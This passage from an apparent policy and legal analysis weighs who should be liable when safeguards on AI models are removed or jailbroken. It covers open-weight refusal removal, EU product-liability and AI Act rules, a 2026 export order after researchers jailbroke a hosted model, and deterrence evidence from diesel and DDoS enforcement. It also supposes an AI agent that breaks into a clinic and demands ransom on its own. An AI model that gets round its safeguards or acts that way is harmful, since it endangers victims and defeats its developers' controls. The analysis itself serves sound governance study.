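But Bowers had an engineer who could describe a better shield. Nobody has yet built tamper-proof refusals for an open-weight model, and filtering the training data does little to prevent hacking. The patient would therefore probably have to argue that publishing the weights was itself careless.

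A court might take that argument seriously if the provider had not looked for dangers. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a company that releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating how people could misuse it or adding reasonably effective safeguards. They think the company could plausibly be liable if a criminal then used the model to build a destructive computer worm. A provider would have a much better defence if it had tested a copy of its model that did not refuse requests and found that it added little to existing hacking tools.

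### Whether liability would end open release

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main basis for suing AI developers. Many other scholars of AI liability prefer alternatives such as strict liability. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence suits general-purpose models better because it is flexible and takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others.

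Those benefits matter a great deal for open-weight models, because under strict liability a provider that gave its model away would pay for the injuries the model caused while earning nothing from most of its benefits. Under negligence, a jury can weigh both the injuries and the benefits when deciding whether releasing the model was reasonable.

Ramakrishnan would also extend negligence law. If a model behaved much as a criminal would, or clearly fell short of the safety people could expect, the victim could put the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. This rule would help less in the clinic case, because the original model would have behaved as expected until the start-up altered it. He would also let victims recover for some economic and emotional injuries, which could help people a model had defrauded or threatened.

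The opposing worry is that no sensible company would publish a model if it had to pay for what strangers did after changing it. A provider might have to defend lawsuits for years over a model that earned it nothing and that it could no longer repair or recall. Insurers would have little idea what to charge. Universities and small laboratories would probably stop publishing first, leaving powerful models to the largest companies. The majority in *Robinson* had a similar concern when it refused to make manufacturers keep track of their machines through every later owner.

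This objection is strong against strict liability but weaker against negligence, because a provider that took reasonable care should win a negligence case. But even a successful defence is expensive, and each American state has its own tort law. A large company could absorb the legal costs, but a university laboratory might not be able to.

People also disagree about whether fewer open releases would be a loss. Those who think models like GLM-5.3 help attackers more than defenders might welcome a rule that made companies hesitate to publish them, while those who think such models help defenders more would want the law to protect providers unless they were plainly reckless.

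### California's rule against blaming the AI

In the clinic case, a human decided to attack, but an AI agent might do something nobody asked for. Suppose the customer had only told the altered model to make money, and it had broken into the clinic and demanded a ransom on its own. The customer, the start-up and the provider would all be tempted to blame the AI.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. The three verbs cover the provider, the start-up and the customer.

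Defendants can still argue about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The provider could say that the harm resulted from the start-up's changes, and the start-up could blame the customer's instructions. In the original version of the clinic case, the section would change almost nothing, because the defendants could blame the hacker instead of the AI.

When the governor signed the bill, Maggy Krell, the assemblywoman behind it, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable. A victim who sues for negligence still has to show that the defendant didn't use ordinary care, which is the general standard in the state's Civil Code according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The law may matter more as AI agents do more work without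 supervision.

### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further by making manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products, including AI models, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product under that directive.

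The new directive covers software, including software that people use over the internet. Its recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, name AI systems. The recitals exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book, so a provider that publishes only a file of weights might argue that the file is information. That argument seems weak, because the weights are made to run on a computer.

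A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The recitals give the examples of a machine operator's lapse of concentration and the behaviour of children, which are very different from deliberately removing a safeguard.

#### When the modifier becomes the manufacturer

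Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, takes on a manufacturer's liability. Product-safety rules may define which changes are substantial. Where they set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk. The next section covers the AI Act's duties on modifiers.

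Removing a model's refusals easily meets the second condition, but it may not meet the first. Careful providers now expect people to remove refusals, and if a provider writes this into its risk assessment, the start-up could argue that the change was foreseen and therefore not substantial. Oddly, the start-up would not have that argument if the provider had never thought about tampering. The start-up might be liable anyway, because a company that puts its own name on a product and presents itself as the manufacturer counts as one.

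The original manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. This defence is close to the *Robinson* defence, but the manufacturer can't use it if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, including one it authorises or consents to.

Licences could therefore matter more in European product liability than they do in contract law. A victim could argue that a permissive licence such as MIT amounts to consent to the modification. Meta, by contrast, could point to its Llama 3.2 licence, which bans removing safety measures, even if it couldn't enforce the ban in practice. Under the recitals, manufacturers don't consent to third-party add-ons merely by failing to prohibit them. Expressly permitting modification goes further than failing to prohibit it, but a court might still decide that general permission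 to change a model isn't consent to removing its refusals.

The provider's position is clearer when it hosts the model. If it lets customers fine-tune the model on its own service, it has authorised modification and can update the software, so it would struggle to describe the result as outside its control.

The directive also differs from New York law when a product was already defective on release, because it doesn't let a manufacturer reduce what it owes the victim by showing that somebody else's act contributed to the harm. If a court found the original model defective, the provider could have to pay the injured patient in full and then try to recover some of the money from the start-up.

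#### Free models and excluded losses

The directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and posts the result for free would probably be exempt. The start-up charges for access, so it would not be exempt. If it built its service on the hobbyist's copy, it could be liable for defects in that copy even if the hobbyist wasn't.

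It is less clear whether the exemption protects a company that gives its weights away. The legislators wanted to avoid hampering research and innovation, but an activity can be commercial without payment. The recitals mention products that a business supplies free as part of a sponsoring campaign. A company that publishes a model to attract customers to its paid services may be doing something similar. If so, the exemption would remove most of the fear of liability for universities and volunteers, but not for the companies behind the most capable open-weight models.

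Many victims of AI misuse would get nothing under the directive, because it covers only certain losses suffered by individuals. The injured patient could claim, but the clinic couldn't. Someone who loses their savings to a scam has suffered pure economic loss, which isn't covered. Nor is a violation of privacy, so a person in a fabricated sexual image could claim only if it also caused a kind of harm that is covered, such as medically recognised psychological harm. Victims without a claim under the directive would have to use other laws, including their country's ordinary rules on negligence.

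### When the victim cannot recover

The person most responsible for the tampering is often the hardest to sue. If the start-up had found its model on a hosting site, the patient might know only the pseudonym of whoever removed the refusals. The directive partly addresses this problem for commercial products. If the victim can't identify a responsible business in the European Union, a distributor is liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within one month. Some online marketplaces have a similar duty, but it applies to platforms where consumers buy from traders, so it probably doesn't cover a site where volunteers share free files.

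A start-up with few assets may be unable to pay for a serious injury, and the threat of a larger award won't make it more careful (see the section on motives). Even a large company may not own enough to compensate everyone if an attack injures thousands of people. Member states are allowed, but not required, to set up compensation schemes for victims whose defendants are insolvent or can't be held liable.

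When the person most to blame can't pay, victims look for someone who can. Robinson had good reason to sue the manufacturer because workers' compensation law generally bars suits against employers, so he probably couldn't sue his own. In the clinic case, the original provider may be the only defendant with money. If so, the patient would get nothing under a strict version of the *Robinson* rule, but a loose version would make the provider pay for harm caused by anyone who alters its model.

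Proving what caused the harm may be even harder. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that people whose bank details are stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. The patient's lawyers would need the customer's computer or the start-up's records, which the start-up may not have kept.

Even with a full record, the patient would have to show that removing the refusals made a difference. If the start-up had altered a model with weak safeguards, such as GLM-5.3, it could argue that the customer would probably have got the same help from the original. It could also point to the thousands of free altered models, though that argument would be weaker if the customer needed a model too large for most people to run.

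European courts can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once a claim looks plausible. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the defendant proves otherwise. These rules would help the patient show what an altered model did, but not identify an unknown hacker.

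Lawsuits are also slow. Robinson's accident happened in 1971 and the final ruling came in 1980. Bowers waited almost ten years. An AI model may be obsolete within months, so a ruling on one may come too late to influence the design of its provider's next several models. Companies can react sooner if they fear being sued, but they need some idea of what a court will expect.

Liability may discourage providers from looking for danger. Reed-Prentice's letter proved that the company knew about the holes, and it would have seriously damaged the company's defence if the majority had thought foreseeability mattered. Where foreseeability does matter, a provider that tests its model with the refusals removed creates evidence that a victim could later use against it. A careful test can also help the provider's defence, but the provider can't know beforehand whether the results will help or hurt.

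Ramakrishnan considers this one of the main weaknesses of relying on tort law, because society depends heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their own models. He argues that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to make sure developers investigate and reduce those risks before anyone gets hurt.

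## Regulatory duties to make safeguards withstand tampering

Regulators can demand working safeguards before anybody gets hurt, whereas courts act afterward. Legislators usually place such duties on the provider, mainly because officials can find it. A company that sells AI in Europe has customers, accounts and usually a legal representative there, while someone who modifies the AI may be known only by a pseudonym.

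Cost is another reason. Lawyers call whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply the "least-cost avoider". In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg argue that this is generally the developer for general-purpose models, which can handle many different tasks. The developer can add a safeguard once, whereas a thousand businesses building on the model would each have to add their own.

A duty on the provider mostly raises C, the cost of defeating the safeguard, in the inequality B > C + pL. It doesn't change p, the tamperer's chance of a penalty, or L, the size of that penalty. The duty can therefore deter tampering only if engineers know how to build safeguards that withstand it, and so far nobody can do that for the refusals in an open-weight model.

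### Europe's two new bans

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bans certain practices outright. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans, which apply from 2 December 2026. The first covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The second covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both extend to altering existing material, so the first ban applies to an app that undresses someone in a holiday photograph, but not to changing the background of a picture that was already intimate.

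A provider is not responsible for every forbidden image that somebody manages to make. It breaks the law if making such material is the system's intended purpose, as with the "nudification" apps that prompted the ban. Otherwise it breaks the law only if all of these are true:

- The system's design or abilities make the material a reasonably foreseeable outcome.
- People can reproduce that outcome.
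- They can do so without significant technical modification.
- The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the material and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

Recital 12 of the regulation describes safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider has to allow for foreseeable misuse, including people getting round the safeguards "without significant technical modification". If a well-known rewording of a request reliably gets past an image generator's safeguards, the provider can't excuse itself by pointing out that users broke the rules.

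Because the duty is tied to the state of the art, it should grow stricter over time. Once one company shows that a better filter is affordable, a regulator can ask why its competitors don't have one. This could matter a great deal, because some companies' models are much harder to jailbreak than others.

### How much modification is "significant"

The law doesn't define what makes a technical modification significant, which matters most for open-weight models. A court could judge significance by the effort the modification took or by its effect on the system.

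If significance depends on effort, removing a model's refusals in ten minutes with a free tool is probably not significant. The provider would then need safeguards that survive such an attack. Recital 12 lists refusal training and filters among the possible measures, but neither would be enough. It also lists data cleaning, which removes material from the training data and is much harder to undo. A provider might therefore be able to publish an image model only if the model had never learned to draw realistic nudity.

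If a change is judged by its effect, removing nearly all of a model's refusals is clearly significant, and the provider would only have to make the model hard to misuse as released. This reading fits better with the rest of recital 12, under which regulators should consider how a provider released its system, "such as open-source releases", when deciding what corrections to expect. A provider of open weights can improve its next version and ask hosting sites to take down altered copies, but it can't repair copies already on other people's computers.

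Leaving out a filter that came with the weights is probably not a significant modification on either reading. A provider that relies only on such a filter is taking a risk.

The table applies the test to four invented cases.

| Case | The original provider | Whoever defeats the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| An app advertises that it undresses people in photographs | In breach, because this is its intended purpose | Nobody, as there is no safeguard to defeat |
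| A well-known trick defeats a hosted image generator, and the provider ignores reports of it | Probably in breach | A business that uses the trick to make the material is in breach |
| One skilled user gets past strong filters, and the provider promptly fixes the weakness | Probably not in breach | The user is in breach if acting for a business |
| A start-up removes the refusals from an open-weight image model and sells it for making fake nudes | Depends on whether the change is significant | In breach, as the provider of a new system |

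Companies that publish only weights may also argue that a bare file of weights falls outside the bans. The bans apply to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs something like a user interface. However, the Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not extend to prohibited practices, and recital 12 refers to open-source releases. A court would probably be reluctant to let a company avoid the bans by leaving out the interface.

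### Deployers who get round safeguards

A deployer breaks the new rules only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Under Recital 12, this includes a deployer who circumvents a provider's safeguards for that purpose. Circumvention alone is not a breach, so an illustrator who gets past a filter to draw a nude of an invented adult does not violate Article 5. Neither does someone who produces a forbidden image by accident.

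The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The ban therefore does not cover a teenager who makes fake nudes of a classmate, or most people who run altered image models at home, although national criminal law may apply. The rule on deployers mainly affects businesses, which have more to lose and are easier to inspect.

Recital 13 allows testers to check whether a system can produce child abuse material if national law gives them a defence. It has no similar allowance for intimate images, but testers can use pictures of consenting adults or of people who don't exist.

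The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, that is €7 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up that took €2 million a year from selling fake nudes would risk a fine of at most €140,000. An order to withdraw the product would threaten such a business much more than the fine.

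Who enforces the bans depends on who built the system. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect a company's premises, order access to its systems, and impose repeated penalties until it cooperates. A start-up that adapts someone else's model will usually deal with a national authority. The businesses most likely to sell altered models may therefore face regulators with less technical expertise.

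### Whether the remover alone should be liable

AlgorithmWatch, a human-rights organisation, supported a ban on sexual deepfakes but wanted to protect providers that had taken reasonable care. Writing for the organisation in *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued that nobody can guarantee that a safeguard will hold. They wanted the law to allow systems whose safeguards people can bypass only with considerable effort. They also thought that a third party that builds its own application on a model and removes the safeguards should be liable instead of the original provider.

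The final text reflects much of this. It requires safeguards to be reasonable and adequate, not perfect, and takes account of open-source releases. But its test is whether circumvention needs a technical modification, while AlgorithmWatch focused on how much effort circumvention takes. The difference matters for a jailbreak that takes an expert 30 hours to find. The expert modifies nothing, and once the jailbreak appears on a forum, others can copy it without effort. Under the final text, the provider then has to deal with it.

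The regulation contains no general rule that liability passes to whoever removed the safeguards. Liability sometimes does pass to them, because a start-up that sells an altered system is its provider. But if the start-up's change was not significant, the original provider could be in breach too. If a hobbyist gave the altered model away, perhaps nobody would be in breach, because placing a system on the market requires a commercial activity under the AI Act, and a hobby probably doesn't qualify.

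AlgorithmWatch has the stronger argument about fairness, since a careful provider has done less wrong than the person who removed its safeguards. But if only that person were liable, regulators would often have nobody to act against. Holding the provider partly responsible is a reasonable compromise, as long as courts don't expect providers of open weights to do the impossible.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

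The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, regardless of their use. Every provider must document its model, with some exceptions for open-source releases. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model against attack. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

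These duties could in principle extend to people who remove safeguards, because someone who changes a model enough becomes the provider of the modified version. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold, which a modification crosses if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

Suppose that a model has 400 billion parameters and its original training took 10^25 operations. The threshold is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A modifier removes its refusals by fine-tuning it on a million tokens, which are words or parts of words. That is roughly the length of eight novels. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and token, so the fine-tuning requires

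6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^6 = 2.4 × 10^18 operations.

The threshold is about 1.4 million times higher. To reach it, the modifier would have to train the model on around 1.4 trillion tokens, a third of what the original developer used. Someone who edits out the refusals without further training would be even further below the threshold.

The Commission had good reasons for choosing a simple computation threshold. A law firm that adapts a model to its contracts can immediately tell that it is far below the limit, and doesn't need to pay for safety tests it may not know how to run. But the rule also exempts people who deliberately remove safeguards, because the threshold depends on how much computation a modification used, not on how it changed the model.

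Anyone who substantially modifies an AI system in a high-risk use, such as recruitment, becomes its provider, regardless of how much computation they used. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then give the new one documentation, describe known failures and allow access for testing. High-risk systems will also have to resist outsiders' attempts to alter how they behave. The European Union has postponed these requirements until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others because the technical standards were late.

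### Judging a modification by its consequences

When the one-third threshold was still a proposal, Hacker and Holweg thought it would miss dangerous changes. In their example, an organisation takes a powerful model and trains it on hate speech. The organisation would have no duty to test the result if the law treated it as an ordinary user. The original developer wouldn't have one either, since it might not know about the change.

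One proposal would keep the threshold for substantial modification and add "consequence scanning", a structured look at who might be affected by a change and how. A modifier would become a provider if the modification crossed the threshold or if the scan showed a major new risk. This was preferred to treating every modification as substantial unless tests showed otherwise. That stricter rule would follow the logic of the AI Act, since even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly, but it would be a heavy burden for small firms.

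For example, connecting a model to a company's ordinary archive would normally be an insubstantial change, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might be substantial. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually be acceptable, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not. Changing the weights to remove refusals would typically count as substantial, even if it took very little computation.

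This test is much better for tampering but less certain. The AI Act's rule on substantial modification covers high-risk systems, and Hacker and Holweg extend it to general-purpose models by analogy. They accept that only the EU's Court of Justice could settle whether the analogy is right. Two firms could also scan the same change and reach different conclusions, whereas a numerical test would give them the same result.

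A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes on a provider's duties, and Hacker and Holweg think the same should apply to general-purpose models. On this view, a start-up that sold an altered model under its own name could become a provider no matter how it had made the changes. However, they think the start-up could easily avoid the rule by using an invented name such as "UnicornGPT" instead.

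For the longer term, they propose replacing the all-or-nothing choice with two tracks. Someone who made a substantial modification would have to assess its risks before release, in proportion to the change. Someone who made a minor one would only need to think through the consequences, keep records and follow the ordinary rules of civil liability. Small companies could use templates.

They also propose a voluntary repository of original models. If an altered model caused harm, an investigator could run the same tests on both versions. If only the altered version produced the harmful behavior, the modification was probably the cause. To encourage providers to take part, a new law could presume that the original was at fault if its provider had not deposited a copy. The provider could still rebut this by showing evidence to a neutral expert in confidence.

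The repository would be least useful for open-weight models, since anyone can already compare an altered copy with the original. It would be more useful for models that customers fine-tune on a provider's service, because the original may disappear when the provider replaces it.

Neither proposal would do much about a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals on purpose, since someone who ignores the provider's wishes is unlikely to file a risk assessment. The duty would work better on a law firm that weakened a model's safeguards by accident or a start-up that openly sold altered models. A regulator could check compliance without having to prove that the altered model hurt anyone.

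### The export order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government acted against an AI provider within days of hearing that someone had defeated the provider's safeguards. It used export controls because it had no law on AI safeguards to apply.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Officials soon learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. CNAS reports that researchers at several other companies had too. Politico reported that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and that the company resisted (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

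On 12 June the Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's staff. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the department's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic didn't comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

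Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the directive a misunderstanding. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. It also said nobody had shown it a jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to a harmful result. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no leading company could release a new model.

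Officials took the report more seriously, describing its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". They may have had other reasons for concern. CNAS notes that Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 describes a jailbreak that AISI developed for single exchanges within hours and extended to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders could not judge how serious the danger was.

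In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 and credited Anthropic with "significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove reports that more than 100 American companies and agencies regained access. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back online the next day with a new filter aimed at the reported method.

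In return, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for government tests. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic didn't keep its commitments. The settlement therefore works much like a regulatory duty, except that it applies to one company and Congress never voted on it.

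### Whether the order was lawful, and what it deterred

A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, found some support in the public record for the government's fear that foreign military intelligence services could use the models. But it found no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

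Export rules restrict the "release" of controlled technology to foreigners. Applying them to a hosted model is legally difficult, partly because users receive its answers but not its weights. Someone could use those answers to train an imitation, a process called distillation, but that possibility probably does not turn access into a release, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. The government might have a better argument if it treated particular answers as controlled technology, but the order named the two models and did not identify any such answers.

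The order also received little review. At a congressional hearing in July, the head of the agency that administers export controls said that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Wide discretion is especially worrying here because the government was already in dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

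Supporters of the order can fairly say it worked quickly, since Anthropic trained the new filter within weeks and agreed to more outside testing. A provider that can suddenly lose its main product also has a strong reason to look for weaknesses before release.

But the order did not directly deter tamperers. Researchers had found the jailbreak, and an attacker who used the same method faced no greater penalty than before. The order instead burdened Anthropic and customers who had done nothing wrong, including security teams that were using the models for defence. Anthropic said weaker models could match what the jailbreak produced. If so, a determined attacker could have switched to one of those.

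An order like this also works best against the providers that already have the most control over their models. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it ran the model on its own or rented computers that it controlled. Nobody could have switched off GLM-5.3, which had far weaker safeguards, after Z.ai published the weights. If governments regularly shut down hosted models over narrow jailbreaks while open-weight ones stayed available, users would have a reason to move to models that are easier to tamper with.

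Such orders might also discourage testing, because a provider that expects one bad report to close its service may prefer that nobody test it. Anthropic opened a new channel for outsiders to report jailbreaks, but it had just promised the government closer cooperation, and a company under less scrutiny might not do the same. Under the review process that CNAS proposes, cutting off public access would be only one of several responses to a jailbreak. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute sets out a fair and transparent procedure.

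### Protecting weights from thieves

A hosted model keeps its outer safeguards, such as filters and account checks, only while its weights stay on computers the provider controls. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without those safeguards, and could then remove its refusals as easily as from any downloaded model. An intruder or a disloyal employee could also alter the weights in place, which might change the model for every customer at once.

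Some legislators have therefore addressed the security of the weights themselves. Illinois adopted a law in 2026 on protecting model weights from theft and tampering. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes and transfers. The European Union's rules for models with systemic risk include a similar cybersecurity duty.

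Duties of this kind are easier to meet than a duty to make refusals permanent, because companies already know a lot about protecting valuable data. They also support the criminal law, since a thief who has to break into a well-protected computer commits an obvious offence and may leave traces. These duties make no difference when a developer publishes a model's weights.

None of these duties applies to the person who downloads a model and removes its refusals. Among the bills before Congress, the COPIED Act would cover only those people who tamper with AI safeguards by removing or altering information about where content came from.

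## What enforcement against tampering has achieved

Nobody appears to have measured whether any law has reduced tampering with AI safeguards. Regulators and companies have mostly reported what they did. China's internet regulator counted the accounts it penalised, and Microsoft took down Storm-2139's website and exposed some of its members, but neither published a count of tampering before and after it acted.

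Such a count would be hard to make. A provider can record the jailbreaks and stolen accounts it detects on a hosted service, but a fall in that number could mean that attackers had given up or had got better at hiding. Nobody can see private copies of downloaded models. Many of the laws are also new. Europe's ban on AI systems that make fake nudes, for example, has applied only since 2 December 2026.

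The best available evidence comes from enforcement against three similar activities: removing emission controls from diesel pickups, selling attacks on other people's internet connections, and making fake nudes with AI. The last is the closest match because services that make fake nudes often use adapted open-weight models.

### Catching people and punishing them

Research on ordinary crime suggests that raising the chance of a penalty (p) deters people more than raising its size (L), although doubling either has the same effect in the inequality B > C + pL. *Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013), a review of the evidence written for economists, found that studies of police presence consistently show a deterrent effect, whether a city hires more officers or deploys them differently. It also found that making long prison sentences longer had at most a modest effect. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence*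 (2016), a US Justice Department summary of another essay that Nagin published in 2013, calls the certainty of being caught a "vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment.

Nagin's later chapter *Deterrence*, written for a series on criminal justice reform, refines the claim by arguing that the certainty of apprehension deters people more than the severity of what follows. For sellers of altered models, the chance of being identified and the chance of losing in court count equally towards p. But if Nagin is right, improving the odds of identifying sellers may deter more of them than improving the odds of winning in court.

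This research is a limited guide to AI. Someone thinking of breaking a car window can see a police officer on the street corner, but someone editing a model at home sees no equivalent. The findings on severity also come mostly from sentences that were already long, and Nagin listed the effect of shorter sentences as a priority for future research. Most people who remove a model's refusals currently face no penalty, and a modest first penalty might deter them more than an extra five years deters a burglar.

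### Diesel pickups without emission controls

American law forbids people to remove a vehicle's emission controls, and forbids companies to sell parts whose main effect is to defeat them. Owners often remove the controls anyway, for more power or lower repair bills. As with an altered AI model, the person who tampers benefits while other people bear most of the harm, in this case by breathing the exhaust.

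In 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that people had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 heavier diesel pickups after 2009 and before 2020, or about 15% of those originally certified with them. The estimate used evidence that the agency's civil investigators had gathered over about five years. Over their lifetimes, these trucks will emit more than 570,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs, and 5,000 extra tons of soot and other particles.

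That is about a ton of extra nitrogen oxides per truck. For comparison, *Real-world NOX emissions from diesel pickup trucks in the United States* (Meyer and Bernard, 2024) reports that more than 5 million passenger and light commercial diesel trucks emitted a total of over 140,000 tons in 2020. The extra pollution from tampering equals about four years of emissions from that fleet.

The EPA's figure shows that a great deal of tampering can occur despite a ban. It doesn't show whether enforcement helped, because nobody knows what the share was in 2010, or what it would have been if the agency had done nothing. According to DieselNet, a reference site on diesel engines, the EPA's estimate seems to have been the first attempt anywhere to measure the scale of emissions tampering.

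The figure also covers only cases the EPA had investigated, so the true total may well be higher. Updating the figure wouldn't necessarily reveal a trend either, because if the agency doubled its investigations, it would probably find more altered trucks even if tampering were falling. Penalties and closed cases have the same weakness, since they rise with the number of investigators as well as offenders.

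California may have done better. Komanoff (2020), in *Takeaways from America's Diesel Pickup Pollution Disaster*, argues that the state has "vanquished emissions tampering". This is a commentator's judgement and not a controlled comparison, but it is plausible. California requires most diesel pickups to pass a smog check every couple of years, so owners who tamper are much more likely to be caught there than in states without inspections.

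Researchers can find out whether diesel tampering is falling because roadside sensors, like those used in Meyer and Bernard's study, measure the exhaust of passing trucks without the owners' cooperation. No such sensor could detect an altered AI model on a home computer.

### Attacks for hire

Researchers have far better data on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many customers seem to be young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Like the trade in AI tampering, booters are cheap and require no skill from the customer, and many users believe they are legal. However, every denial-of-service attack has a target, so researchers can count attacks even when they can't identify the attackers.

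*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used two sets of figures. One came from decoy machines, which attackers mistook for useful equipment and which had recorded attacks worldwide since 2014. The other was the running totals that booters displayed on their websites, presumably as advertising. Booters could have faked these, but the totals fell when the decoy figures did.

The researchers modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and for seasonal changes such as school holidays. They found five periods when there were far fewer attacks than the model predicted, each of which followed a widely known event.

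| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closed its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A court sentenced a man over a booter called vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seized Webstresser, the largest booter, and arrested its alleged operators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A court sentenced an author of Mirai, a tool for very large attacks, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
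| The FBI seized 15 web addresses and arrested three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The deepest fall followed the sentencing of the Mirai author, but Collier and colleagues don't attribute much of it to the sentence. Other events were disrupting the market at the time, the size of the fall varied a lot between countries, and several other well-publicised sentences in the same period had no detectable effect. They give more weight to the two broad disruptions, in October 2016 and December 2018, which made it harder for customers to find any working booter. Seizing Webstresser alone mostly moved its customers to other booters.

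The October 2016 disruption took remarkably little effort. Several events led up to it, including arrests and some enormous attacks, but the immediate cause was a phone call between an FBI agent and the forum's owner.

The researchers found the drops first and matched them to events afterwards, so some matches could be coincidences. Only five of about a dozen police actions, court cases and other events in the period matched a significant drop. But differences between countries make coincidence less likely. The December 2018 seizures had no significant effect on attacks against France, where many customers probably used French-language booters. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police who led the operation.

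#### Adverts from the police

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when young people in the country searched for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The adverts warned that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on Britain had been rising, but they levelled off during the campaign and didn't start growing again until August. Attacks on the United States, where the adverts didn't run, grew faster than before.

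Collier and colleagues think the adverts undermined a popular belief that using a booter was harmless and more or less legal, and that this mainly deterred people who had never tried one. They doubt that the adverts made people weigh up their chances of going to prison.

Similar campaigns have mostly failed to reproduce this finding. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) tested seven of them in six European countries, comparing attacks on each country with attacks on neighbours that ran no adverts. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% during the campaign in Portugal but rose by 30% during one in the Netherlands. The results may differ because British police were also visiting suspects at home during the original campaign. A home visit is much better evidence than an advert that the police know who you are, so this explanation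 would fit Nagin's findings. The original result may also have been partly due to chance.

#### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

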